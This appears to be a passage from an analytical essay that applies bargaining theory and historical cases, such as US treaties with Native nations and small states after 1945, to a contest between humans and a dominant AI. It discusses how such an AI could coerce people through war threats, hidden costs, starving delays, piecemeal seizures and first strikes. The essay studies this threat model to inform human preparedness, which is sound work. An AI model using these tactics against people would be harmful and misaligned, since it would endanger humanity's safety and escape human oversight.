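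In the running example, the sides would first agree that A gets at least 0.85 and B at least 0.02, because each could expect that much from a war. They would still have to divide the remaining 0.13. If a fight over that remainder had the same odds and proportional costs, A could expect 85 per cent of it and B 2 per cent, leaving a smaller remainder to divide in the same way. Repeating this indefinitely gives A about 0.977 and B about 0.023.

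B's share is then barely above the 0.02 it expects from war, and much less than the 0.085 it gets from Nash's solution. The result depends on how a war would cause damage. If fighting destroyed 13 per cent of the prize and the winner took the rest, as in Goldstein's version, B would expect about 0.087 from a war and would get 0.10 from the deal, equal to its chance of winning. Under this theory, humans would benefit more from ensuring that a war would destroy part of what the AI could win than from any skill at dividing the savings.

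A dominant AI has little reason to object to this rule. It would not have to respect existing holdings or give up any threat that it could profitably carry out, and it would keep almost all the gains from avoiding a war. B would have no good reason to refuse either, since 0.023 is still better than fighting.

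## Outside options and what a weaker party can claim

In the running example, Nash's solution gives B 0.085 because it treats war as the automatic result of failed talks. But one side has to start a war, and an AI whose offer is refused could keep negotiating. War is then an outside option, an alternative that a side can take by ending the talks. An outside option affects a deal differently from an automatic fallback, and in some circumstances the difference nearly doubles B's share.

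### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard game for studying bargaining in 1982. One player proposes how to split a prize worth 1. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. They can alternate offers forever, and neither is bound by earlier offers. Both want to settle soon because a share received one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is less than 1 but close to 1 for a very patient player.

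If players could bluff, almost any split could result. A player who swore never to take less than 0.9 would get 0.9 from anyone who believed it. Rubinstein rules this out by counting only strategies that each player would still want to follow at every point in the game, whatever had happened before. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that a player can dismiss a "final offer" as bombast unless the player making it would gain by carrying out the threat.

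Let v be the share that the player making an offer can get. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, which is worth v in the next period and δv now. The responder therefore accepts δv and refuses anything less, and the proposer keeps the rest:

v = 1 − δv, so v = 1 / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 of the prize and the responder 0.474. If δ is 0.99, the split is 0.5025 to 0.4975. Patient players split the prize almost equally, and they agree in the first period because both can work out what would follow a refusal.

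This derivation assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other outcome is possible. Let M be the most that a proposer could get under any strategies that meet Rubinstein's condition, and m the least. A responder can never expect more than δM from refusing, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these conditions imply that M is at most 1/(1 + δ) and m is at least 1/(1 + δ). Since M can't be smaller than m, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

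Strength doesn't affect the outcome of the game so far. An AI that could win any war but couldn't start one would get about half.

### Letting the stronger side walk away

Suppose two patient people are dividing $100, and a player who has just refused an offer can end the talks and take an outside option. If one of them could get $30 elsewhere, she might threaten to leave unless she gets more than $50. The other can ignore the threat, because she would get $20 less by leaving than by accepting $50. If she could get $70 elsewhere, she would leave rather than accept $50. The other then has to offer her $70, but no more, because that is enough to keep her.

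Under the outside option principle, an outside option changes nothing unless it is worth more than the player would get anyway, in which case the player gets exactly its value. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton proved the principle in 1988 for games of this kind. The political scientist Robert Powell has used a similar game to work out when a state will demand changes to the existing division.

War is worth 0.85 to the AI in the running example, well over half, so the AI gets 0.85 and B keeps 0.15. The AI would fight if B offered it less, but it can't hold out for 0.90, because B would refuse and then offer 0.85, and the AI would gain nothing by fighting. If the AI makes the first offer and δ is 0.99, it can get 0.8515, because B would give up a little to avoid a period's delay.

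B's 0.15 is also the most that the AI would concede to avoid a war. The AI gets as much as it would by fighting, and B gets everything that the two sides save by not fighting. This is close to the best result that bargaining theory offers people facing a dominant AI, although the most the AI would concede may be tiny.

The principle stops helping B once B's share reaches a half. If fighting cost the AI 0.60, war would be worth only 0.30 to it and B's ceiling would be 0.70. Half the prize would then be worth more to the AI than war, so its option to fight would not affect the bargain, and they would split the prize equally.

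### Which efforts pay

In a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the AI makes one proposal and refuses to discuss any other. B accepts any offer slightly better than war, so B gets 0.02. The table compares the outside option principle with this result and with Nash's even split of the savings. Each row after the first changes one number in the running example.

| | Outside option principle | Even split of the savings | AI's take-it-or-leave-it offer |
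|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.02 |
| Fighting costs B nothing | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Fighting costs the AI 0.10 instead of 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| The AI's chance of winning is 0.85 instead of 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.07 |

The second row shows the value of shelters, food stores and vaccines, which reduce what people would lose in a war. If the AI can dictate terms, the deal improves for people by the full amount of that reduction. If the two sides split the savings from avoiding war, it improves by half as much. Under the outside option principle, these preparations don't change the deal at all, though people would still want them in case the talks failed.

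In the third row, people have made it more costly for the AI to fight, for example by preparing to destroy things it wants. They get the full benefit of this under the outside option principle, but no benefit against an AI that can dictate terms. Better odds of winning bring the full benefit under every rule, but they are the hardest thing for a weak side to improve.

Suppose B prepares a scorched-earth defence that would lower each side's payoff from war by 0.05. Under the outside option principle, B's share rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Under Nash's solution, which splits the gains from avoiding war equally, it stays at 0.085. If the AI can dictate terms, it falls from 0.02 to nothing, because war would be even worse for B. The choice of rule matters most to people who expect a war to wipe them out, because their own losses lower their share under Nash's solution but not under the outside option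 principle.

Negotiation textbooks focus on improving your own fallback, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, recommends also working out the other side's fallback and considering whether to worsen it. His examples are commercial, such as filing a lawsuit in a favourable court, and he warns that such moves can provoke irrational escalation. The outside option principle supports his advice for people bargaining with a dominant AI, but his warning applies to them even more.

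An AI needs a way to bind itself before it can dictate terms. Suppose it demands 0.98 and B offers 0.86. Fighting is worth only 0.85 to the AI, so it would accept B's offer if it could. For the demand to work, B must believe that the AI can no longer accept less. B might try the same tactic, and if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they fight. In a model by Vincent Crawford, described in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a side that backs down from its demand suffers a loss of uncertain size. The talks can then fail, and increasing that loss doesn't necessarily make failure less likely.

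A weaker side may also have to state its claim before it knows whether the stronger one will opt out. Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, study a game in which one player claims a share while the other simultaneously either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment, in which case the first gets nothing. If B were the first player, its best claim would depend on what the AI expected it to claim. An AI that expected B to ask for 0.20 would opt out, even if B had decided to ask for 0.10. People would therefore benefit from a reputation for modest claims, which is hard to build with an opponent they have never faced.

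### Who can leave, and when

The outside option principle depends on the rule that the AI can attack only after it has refused an offer from B, which always gives B a last chance to prevent a war. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think that this rule fits traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with markets where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone. In those markets, a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, so a threat that the offer is final may be credible.

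Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, describes a 1994 model by Shaked in which only one player can leave, and only right after the other refuses its offer. If the AI is that player, B makes the first offer, and a war would leave B with nothing, then the AI gets 0.90 instead of 0.85 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.99, the model has many possible outcomes, in which the AI gets anything from about 0.86 to 0.99.

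In another model that Cunyat discusses, by Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics, either player can leave after any refusal. If war would give the AI 0.85 and B 0.02, and both players are very patient, every division in the bargaining range is possible, from 0.85 for the AI to 0.98. If δ is below about 0.87 and the AI makes the first offer, it gets 0.98 and B gets 0.02, as if the AI could dictate terms.

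Whether the AI's threat to attack is credible depends on what both sides expect to happen next. Suppose the AI demands 0.95 and B refuses. If both expect B's next offer to be 0.85, the AI does better to attack now than wait, so B should have accepted the 0.95. If both expect a more generous offer, the AI would rather wait, and B can safely refuse. The two expectations are equally rational.

A dominant AI would probably be closer to the telephone dealer than to the trader in a bazaar. If it had secretly prepared to attack, it could do so within seconds of a refusal, while governments would need days to agree on a counter-offer. People could reduce this disadvantage by making a standing offer in advance, perhaps of 0.86. The AI could accept it as quickly as it could attack, so it would have no reason to attack when they refused to give more. But the offer would have to come from somebody with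 the authority to hand over what they promised.

Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested the timing effect in the laboratory by comparing a bargaining game where only the responder could leave after a refusal with one where the proposer could leave too. In theory, the player who makes the first offer should get significantly more in the second game, because the other player can no longer gain by threatening delay. Sloof reports that the results confirm this, but only after he allows for a factor that the basic theory omits.

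### War by accident, patience and time

The outside option principle also assumes that war happens only if somebody chooses it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes bargainers who settle because they dislike waiting from those who settle because they fear that the talks will break down. Both cases lead to Nash's solution when periods are short, but with different fallbacks. If the sides bargain under a constant risk of accidental war, caused perhaps by a false alarm or a third party, their fallbacks are their war payoffs. B then gets 0.085, even though the AI never has to threaten anything.

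Real bargainers would have both reasons to settle, since they discount delay and risk an accidental war. The survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein gives a formula that combines the accident rate and the discount rate. If the two rates are equal, the formula gives the AI about 0.71, ignoring its option to attack. Since attacking is worth 0.85, the AI gets 0.85 and B still gets 0.15. The risk of accidents starts to reduce B's share only when the accident rate is more than about five times the discount rate. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, that threshold is an accidental war about every four years. So B could tolerate some risk of accidents without getting a worse deal, though it would still face the risk of war.

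Unequal patience can do more harm. When the sides bargain quickly and neither has an outside option, the AI's share is

B's discount rate / (the AI's discount rate + B's discount rate)

If B is nine times as impatient as the AI, the AI gets 0.90 and B gets 0.10 instead of 0.15. The AI has no need to threaten war, which would give it only 0.85. If B is 49 times as impatient, B gets 0.02, and only its option to fight stops its share from falling further. People who need food this winter are in a weak position against an AI that can wait a century. They would gain little if the AI were impatient, because it could still get 0.85 by attacking.

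Delay can also reduce each side's payoff by a fixed amount per period instead of a fraction of its share. In that version of Rubinstein's game, the player that loses less per period gets the whole prize if it makes the first offer, however small the difference. This result is extreme, but it shows how much a small advantage in waiting can increase a player's share.

The stronger side may be able to choose how much delay harms the other side. An AI could do this by slowing food deliveries while it negotiated. In the model in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players' actions during the talks determine what each receives until they agree, and the game can then have several outcomes. Sebenius gives a commercial example in which time strengthens one side's finances and is bankrupting the other, so the first side's best alternative to a deal may be to keep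 talking and keep refusing.

The sides' peaceful incomes while they negotiate also matter. When analyzing a strike, for instance, economists use each side's income during the strike as its fallback in Nash's solution. Suppose the AI gets 0.3 and B gets 0.5 while they negotiate, and a deal would bring the total back to 1. Without the option of war, they would split the extra 0.2 equally, and B would get 0.6. If war is worth 0.85 to the AI, B again gets only 0.15. B's income during negotiations improves its deal only when war is worth less to the AI than a peaceful bargain.

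Keeping the present arrangement in force during talks can even help the side that wants to change it. In *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, a worker with a job offer renegotiates pay while the old contract still applies, and can leave if either side refuses a proposal. If the outside offer is at least as good as the current wage, the worker can get more than the outside offer. An AI that held a share of 0.3 and could get 0.85 by fighting would be in a similar position, with the old division serving as its contract, so it might get more than 0.85.

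The AI's future strength can also affect a deal made today. Cunyat describes a 1994 model by Rubio in which an outside option changes in value over time. The option affects the bargain if it is valuable enough at just one later date, because both players can reason backwards from that date. Suppose war is worth nothing to the AI now but will be worth 0.85 once waiting has reduced the prize's value by a tenth. The AI can then claim about 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.815, today. People who could see that an AI was about to become dominant would already be in a weak bargaining position, unless they could use their remaining strength to stop it.

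Concessions can make leaving the negotiation more attractive to the side that receives them. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, also described by Cunyat, each offer improves the other side's outside option. The players respond by making offers they don't mean seriously, and they settle late. An offer to hand over power stations in stages could have the same effect if each stage made the AI better able to fight for the rest.

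### More than two parties

Humanity is made up of many parties, and there might be several powerful AIs. Rubinstein's game no longer predicts a single outcome when three players must all agree. In an example by Shaked, three players take turns proposing a division, and if δ is at least a half, any division can result. The outcome depends on the players' expectations, because each refuses to depart from whatever division they all expect. If every government had to approve a settlement with an AI, the theory would give little guidance on how the governments would share B's part of the prize, or even on how large that part would be.

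Competition between AIs would help people more. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can deal with one of two buyers. Suppose the seller is a country with the only advanced chip factory, which is worth 1 to one AI and 0.8 to another. The principle predicts that the country sells to the first AI for 0.8, since the second would pay up to that much. Abreu and Manea find that with patient players any price from 0.5 to 1 is possible, as are costly delay and a sale to the wrong buyer. They propose refinements to the theory to address these extra outcomes. The country has this advantage only while the AIs compete. If they act together as one dominant AI, or if either can seize the factory, the second buyer is no longer an alternative.

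### How people bargain in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle on people in *An outside option experiment*. They compared it with the usual method of the time, which treated an outside option as the fallback in Nash's solution. The two predictions differ most when the option is good but not good enough to take. For the bargainer with $100 to divide and $30 elsewhere, the older method predicts a share of $65 and the principle predicts $50. The principle's prediction did well in the comparison, but Cunyat notes that many other experiments contradict the principle, despite its wide acceptance among economists.

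Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) study stronger bargainers. Their subjects earned their fallback payments rather than being assigned them, then took part in either unstructured bargaining or Nash's demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time and get what they asked for if the claims are compatible. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half the prize, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. The AI in the running example is in roughly the same position.

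The subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe as a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. Under Nash's solution, each extra dollar of fallback should raise a player's payoff by 50 cents. The outside option principle might explain some of the weak response, since it predicts that raising a fallback has no effect while it stays below half the prize. But above half, it predicts that each extra dollar of fallback brings a full dollar, so it can't explain a weak response from the strongest players. Some of them may have felt that an equal split was fair and asked for less than they could have got.

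A weaker party would do well against an opponent that favors equal splits, but these experiments give little reason to expect that of a dominant AI, because the subjects were people bargaining with each other over modest sums. Language models might pick up the same tendency from human writing, or training for profitable negotiation might remove it. A good experiment would give two AI agents fallbacks known to both, raise one fallback from below half the prize to well above it, and vary which agent could leave after a refusal. There seems to be no sound experiment of this kind yet, and even a good one would test today's models at low stakes.

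## When existing holdings survive and when power redraws them

Humans control almost everything today, so they most need to know whether an AI that could beat them would leave the present division alone. Powell (1996) studied this problem for states in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* and concluded that a large difference in power does not by itself upset a division. War becomes a danger when a side holds less than it could expect to win by fighting.

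Scholars of international relations had long disagreed about whether war is less likely when rivals are evenly matched or when one is far stronger. Some argued that equals restrain each other's demands. Others argued that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, because its rival would be foolish to resist. Powell thought both effects were real. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

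### Who can demand a change

Powell adapted Rubinstein's game of alternating offers in two ways. A side that receives an offer can attack instead of accepting or refusing it, and each side keeps using what it already holds while they bargain. The second change explains why holdings can survive. In Rubinstein's game, nobody gets anything until there is a deal, so two patient players split the prize equally. In Powell's game, a side that refuses an offer keeps its present share, so asking for more achieves nothing unless the side asking would rather fight than go on as before.

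Powell calls such a side dissatisfied. If A holds a share q and both sides value resources linearly, the conditions are:

A is dissatisfied if p − c_A > q

B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c_B > 1 − q

At most one side ever has a reason to fight, because adding the two inequalities gives 1 − c_A − c_B > 1, which is impossible when fighting costs anything.

If neither side is dissatisfied, nothing changes. If A is dissatisfied, B offers it a share of p − c_A, which makes accepting as good as fighting. A can't hold out for more, because it keeps only its smaller original share while talks continue, and B is happy to stall. As long as each side knows the other's costs, they never fight.

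In the running example, any division that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.98 survives. If the AI holds only 0.30, it can credibly demand 0.85, and the humans' share falls from 0.70 to 0.15, the same share that the outside option principle gives them. The table shows how this changes with the AI's power when fighting costs humans 0.08.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | AI's conflict cost (c_A) | AI holdings that survive | Most humans can hold undisturbed | AI's share after talks, if it starts with 0.30 |
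|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 to 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Existing holdings therefore survive if they fall between p − c_A and p + c_B, a band around the balance of power that narrows as the costs of conflict fall. Humans can lose holdings well before an AI is dominant. At these costs, a human share of 0.70 is secure only if the AI's chance of winning is at most 0.35.

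The band protects both sides, but not equally. Humans can hold more than their chance of winning would justify, but only by up to c_A, which is small when the AI can win with few losses. The AI can hold more than its chance of winning by up to c_B, which could be huge. If the AI had come to own 0.97 of everything through trade, humans in the running example would be worse off fighting to get any of it back. If their losses from a war would be 0.10 or more, they would not fight even if they had nothing.

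Powell also allows for risk-averse sides, which are satisfied with smaller shares. In the running example, an AI whose utility was the square root of its share would be satisfied with about 0.72, so humans could keep 0.28 undisturbed instead of 0.15.

### When humans don't know the AI's costs

War breaks out in Powell's model only when the sides are uncertain. He assumes that both know p but that neither knows the other's cost of fighting. The satisfied side must guess what offer will prevent an attack. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but leaves the satisfied side with less, so it will often choose to run some risk of war.

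Powell works out the size of that risk when each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the value of the whole prize. If g is the gap between A's chance of winning and the share it holds, then:

Probability of war = g − g², when g is at most 0.5

Probability of war = 0.25, when g is larger

A gap of 0.1 gives a 9 per cent chance of war and a gap of 0.3 gives 21 per cent. An AI that holds 0.30 and would win with probability 0.9 is well into the range where the chance of war is one in four.

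That figure depends on the assumption about costs, and a dominant AI would not plausibly lose as much by fighting as the whole prize is worth. Suppose that humans know only that the AI's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.10, and that their own cost is 0.08. By Powell's method, their best offer to the AI is 0.89. The AI attacks if its cost is below 0.01, which has a 10 per cent chance. Humans get 0.101 on average from this offer, compared with a certain 0.100 from offering 0.90, which an AI with any cost of fighting would accept.

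If war would cost humans 0.10 or more, even this gamble isn't worth taking, and they should offer 0.90 at once. People who feared extinction would do best to offer enough to satisfy the toughest AI they thought possible. An AI whose true cost was 0.05 could then get 0.90 instead of 0.85 by keeping that cost secret. Humans therefore have reason to learn as much as they can about the AI's cost of war, since a cost they can't verify hardly protects their holdings.

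Powell's main conclusion holds under many changes to these assumptions. War is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether that division is even or lopsided. He thinks this may explain why earlier statistical studies disagreed. One found that evenly matched states fought less, others found the opposite, and another found one pattern in the nineteenth century and the reverse in the twentieth. Most of them ignored what each state already held. But Powell had no good way to measure that either, so his result is hard to test across many wars. A long relationship in which the division of power clearly diverged from the division of holdings offers a better test.

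### United States treaties with Native nations

When the United States became independent, Native nations held most of the land that it would later claim. At first their holdings roughly matched their strength. *Reservations and Federal Power*, a chapter in a book on tribal sovereignty, notes that President Washington considered treaties a more efficient way to get land than war, because the tribes and the United States had similar military strength. Plains Humanities dates the end of this rough parity to the years after 1812, when the balance of population swung towards European Americans. Native people, pressed by settlers and often poor, rarely had any option but to sell.

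Anderson and McChesney break each land dispute into two decisions. Settlers and Native people first choose whether to press their claims or drop them. If both press, they either negotiate or fight. In the early years, tribes often seemed willing to drop their claims, and when they didn't, the two sides usually negotiated a sale. Until about 1830 they signed treaties often and fought few battles. According to the Independent Institute, payments for Indian land had totaled about $800 million by the twentieth century.

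This fits Powell's result reasonably well, since land changed hands on a large scale without much war. His result also implies that the terms should have grown worse for the tribes as the United States grew stronger. The political scientist Arthur Spirling tested this in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), which covers almost 600 documents signed between 1784 and 1911. He digitized them and measured how similar their language was. He used these similarities, along with documents that historians already regarded as typical of one kind or another, to rate how harsh each treaty's requirements were for the tribe. He then looked at when the average harshness changed.

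*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) reports that treaty terms turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Historians had pointed to 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes and gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements, but Spirling found little sign that this mattered.

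This is good evidence that terms follow power, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Cotton planters' demand for land in the South was also growing in the 1820s, and a buyer who wants more land may write harsher treaties even if nobody's military strength has changed. The treaties also show what a tribe agreed to give up, not what it had left afterwards, and Spirling notes that the United States did not always deliver what it promised.

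Spirling concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. The 1871 reform changed who on the American side approved agreements with the tribes, and by then the United States had been driving hard bargains for half a century. The reform gave the tribes no new protection, so it can't show whether a court or an outside guarantor would have helped them.

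The United States stopped making treaties with the tribes partly because it had grown so much stronger. *Reservations and Federal Power* argues that the House could end treaty-making because the government now had a standing army, Gatling guns and railroads to supply its troops. Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868, as American Indian magazine's *1871* recounts, but declared that it would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation. Besides losing land, the tribes had therefore lost their standing as parties with whom the United States had to make treaties.

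### Why the fighting increased

Spirling's treaties turned harsher in the 1820s, but in the other study battles did not outnumber treaties until the 1840s. For about two decades, growing American power seems to have led mainly to worse treaty terms. In Powell's model, war does not occur when both sides know the costs, so something besides the change in power has to explain the later fighting.

Anderson and McChesney's explanation is the standing army. It shifted the cost of fighting from settlers to the federal government, and they argue, in a passage quoted by Barely a Blog, that it also "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". Officers needed battles for promotion, and according to Reason, military leaders used the "Indian problem" to justify keeping a large force after the Civil War, while settlers learned to lobby Washington for land. These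 groups lost little from a war or even gained from it, so a tribe could offer them little that was worth more than fighting.

Anderson returned to the subject in a 1995 book, which the historian Bradley Birzer reviews in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (2017). According to the book, the government turned from treaties to warfare partly because better communications let it coordinate attacks, but more because military power became concentrated after the Mexican and Civil Wars.

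The army's effect is hard to separate from other changes that happened at the same time. Settlement reached the Plains, where Anderson and McChesney think tribes' property rights were less clearly defined, which makes land harder to buy. Railroads and better weapons made war easier for whoever was fighting it. And *Military Learning and Adaptation Shaped by Social Context* (2018) argues that the regular army did more than citizen-soldiers to defeat Native Americans over the whole period from 1790 to 1890. If so, settlers also relied on the regular army in the years of frequent treaties, and the contrast between the two periods is less sharp than the standing-army account suggests.

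A more basic objection is that counting battles and treaties separately hides the violence behind the treaties. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model an encounter in four steps:

1. Settlers arrive and choose how much violence to use against the people living there.
2. Those people choose how strongly to resist.
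3. The government offers a payment for the land.
4. The people accept it, or refuse and go to war, which they lose with some probability.

Settlers in the model use violence, which here includes threats, settlement that cuts off food, and the spread of disease, to reduce what they have to pay. They use more of it when it is easy for them, when resistance is hard for the other side, and when the people they want to move are closely tied to their land. A people that depends heavily on the settler economy is more likely to get an offer it will accept, because the settlers' payment is worth more to it.

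These results come from a model illustrated with historical examples, so they don't measure how far violence lowered prices. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo draw on the legal scholar Eric Kades, who describes laws that encouraged dense settlement, which spread disease among tribes and thinned the game they hunted. The government was also the only lawful buyer, so a tribe could not sell to a rival bidder.

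Such tactics are also evidence about how the gains from avoiding war were divided. Under the outside option principle, making war worse for the weaker side doesn't change the deal. It helps the stronger side only if it also improves that side's odds of winning, or if that side can dictate terms. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, the government makes the last offer, so the payment falls to whatever the tribe would get by refusing. Hunger and disease would also have weakened the tribes militarily, so we can't tell from the history which effect mattered more. But the history does suggest that a stronger side may try to worsen the weaker side's fallback.

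### Small states that outlasted a gap in power

Many small states have kept their independence since 1945 beside neighbours that could have overrun them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal finds in *State Death* that the violent takeover of whole states, once a common danger, became very rare after 1945. States still disappear, but The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes her finding that voluntary unions and break-ups, such as those of Germany and Czechoslovakia, far outnumber conquests. North Vietnam's takeover of the South in 1975 is the clearest exception.

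In her statistical analysis of the risk of state death over time, Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Geography mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

If holdings followed the balance of power between neighbours, more small states would have lost theirs. Fazal attributes their survival to a norm against conquest, which the League of Nations first set down and the United States upheld after 1945. In Powell's model, such a norm raises the aggressor's conflict cost or lowers its chance of winning. Iraq conquered Kuwait within days in 1990, so its chance of winning against Kuwait alone was close to 1, but a coalition led by the United States drove it out in 1991. Kuwait's holdings survived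 because the relevant balance of power included the coalition. South Vietnam fits the same pattern, as it fell two years after American troops left.

Another explanation is that conquest stopped being worth the trouble, for the reasons given by Brooks and by Coe and Markowitz. The sudden change in 1945 counts against this, because the gains from conquest probably declined more gradually. But the date doesn't prove that the norm against conquest caused the change either. American military dominance and nuclear weapons arrived at the same time, and either could have protected small states without anyone believing that conquest was wrong.

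The record is also less reassuring once we count the loss of parts of countries. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected more complete data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take parts of states had stayed far more common than earlier studies suggested. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Fazal described Russia's seizure of Crimea as weakening the norm against conquest.

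Powell's model assumes that any use of force starts a war, so it leaves out the possibility of taking a piece at a time. Powell contrasts it with an earlier model by Fearon, in which one state presents the other with a fait accompli, a change that will stand unless the other goes to war to reverse it. In the running example, fighting is worth 0.02 to humans. If the AI could seize assets without starting a war, it could leave humans with slightly more than 0.02, and they would do better to accept the loss than to fight. The AI could do this even if it already held 0.90, a division that stays unchanged in Powell's game. The band around the balance of power protects the weaker side only if that side, or someone else, will treat any seizure as an act of war.

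Altman's results and Fazal's are compatible. The norm, or the power behind it, seems to have protected states from elimination much better than from losing some of their territory. A state can also be taken over without any change to its borders. The 2022 essay *The Return of Conquest?* counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to change their governments, not their borders.

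### How far the history carries over to AI

A dominant AI is by definition one that would probably defeat everyone else combined, so there would be no coalition to reverse a seizure. The best evidence on small states therefore doesn't apply directly. The closer comparison is how the United States has treated states it could easily conquer. It has overthrown some of their governments but has rarely tried to annex their land since 1945, even though nobody could have stopped it.

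The same country took nearly all of the land of the Native nations a century earlier, so superior power can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that it had more to gain from conquest then. Nineteenth-century settlers wanted land to farm and did not need the labour of the people on it, whereas by the late twentieth century it was cheaper for the United States to buy what its neighbours produced than to rule them. It also had a reputation for restraint to protect among its allies. An AI that needed land and energy, and had little use for human work, would be more like the settlers.

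The comparison with the settlers also has limits, some of which favour humans. The United States was not a single decision-maker. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how Washington sent troops under Josiah Harmar to remove Americans who had settled on land guaranteed to tribes by treaty, yet more settlers kept coming. An AI that could control all its copies would be able to keep them behind an agreed line. It would also bear the losses from its own conflicts, whereas settlers could call on a federal army, and it would not necessarily have officers who wanted promotion.

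But divisions within the United States sometimes helped the tribes. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo extend their model to include activists who make resistance less costly, as veterans did when they joined protesters against the Dakota Access Pipeline. In the extended model, the tribe resists more, faces less violence and gets a better price, even though the imbalance of power remains. A unified AI might have no internal factions that could side with the weaker party.

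Powell also assumes that it makes no difference who attacks first. Between humans and an AI it might make a great deal of difference, because either could gain by surprising the other. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first and 0.80 if humans did. Fighting would then be worth 0.90 to the AI and 0.12 to humans. The AI would be dissatisfied with less than 0.90, and humans would be dissatisfied if the AI held more than 0.88, so no division would satisfy both and the band would disappear. A first-strike advantage empties the band whenever it exceeds the two sides' combined conflict costs. Here the advantage is 0.15 and the costs are 0.13. Those costs shrink as the AI becomes able to win with smaller losses.

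Finally, Powell's model has only two sides, but several AIs of similar strength might compete for what humans hold. Competition could get humans better terms, but it could also endanger their holdings, as rivalry between neighbors endangered Fazal's buffer states. An AI that would otherwise have left human power stations and chip factories alone might seize them to keep them from a rival.

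## Whether a bargain made under threat binds the weaker side

When a weaker side gives up land to avoid a war, it has made a bargain. Bargaining theory can predict roughly what it will give up, but not whether it then has a duty to keep the bargain. Philosophers disagree about that, mainly because they disagree about the conditions under which a bargain must begin to create duties. The answer also matters to the stronger side, since people who feel no duty to keep a bargain will keep it only while they expect to suffer for breaking it.

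### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

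Hume's reason is that the duty of justice, which for him mostly concerns property and promises, comes entirely from its usefulness. He argues for this by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now claims the air. If people cared about strangers as much as themselves, they wouldn't need fences. After a shipwreck, a survivor may grab whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it. In each case the rules stop being useful, so the duty to follow them lapses. The same is true of rules protecting the weaker creatures. People ordinarily accept limits on what they can take because everyone is safer when others do the same, but the strong would gain no safety by accepting limits towards creatures who can't hurt them.

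Hume's creatures are the extreme case in the bargaining model, where the stronger side is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, so the weaker side can get nothing by bargaining. On Hume's account, no bargain binds these creatures, because people should keep promises to preserve mutual trust, and trust has no role between a master with absolute command and a servant with no choice.

Few real groups are this weak, and Hume's comparisons show how easily the strong can misjudge the weakness of others. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians tempted Europeans to compare the relationship to that between humans and animals. The treaties that the United States signed with tribes while they could still fight suggest that this was a mistake. Hume also writes that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women can usually break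 up the alliance and win a share of the rights.

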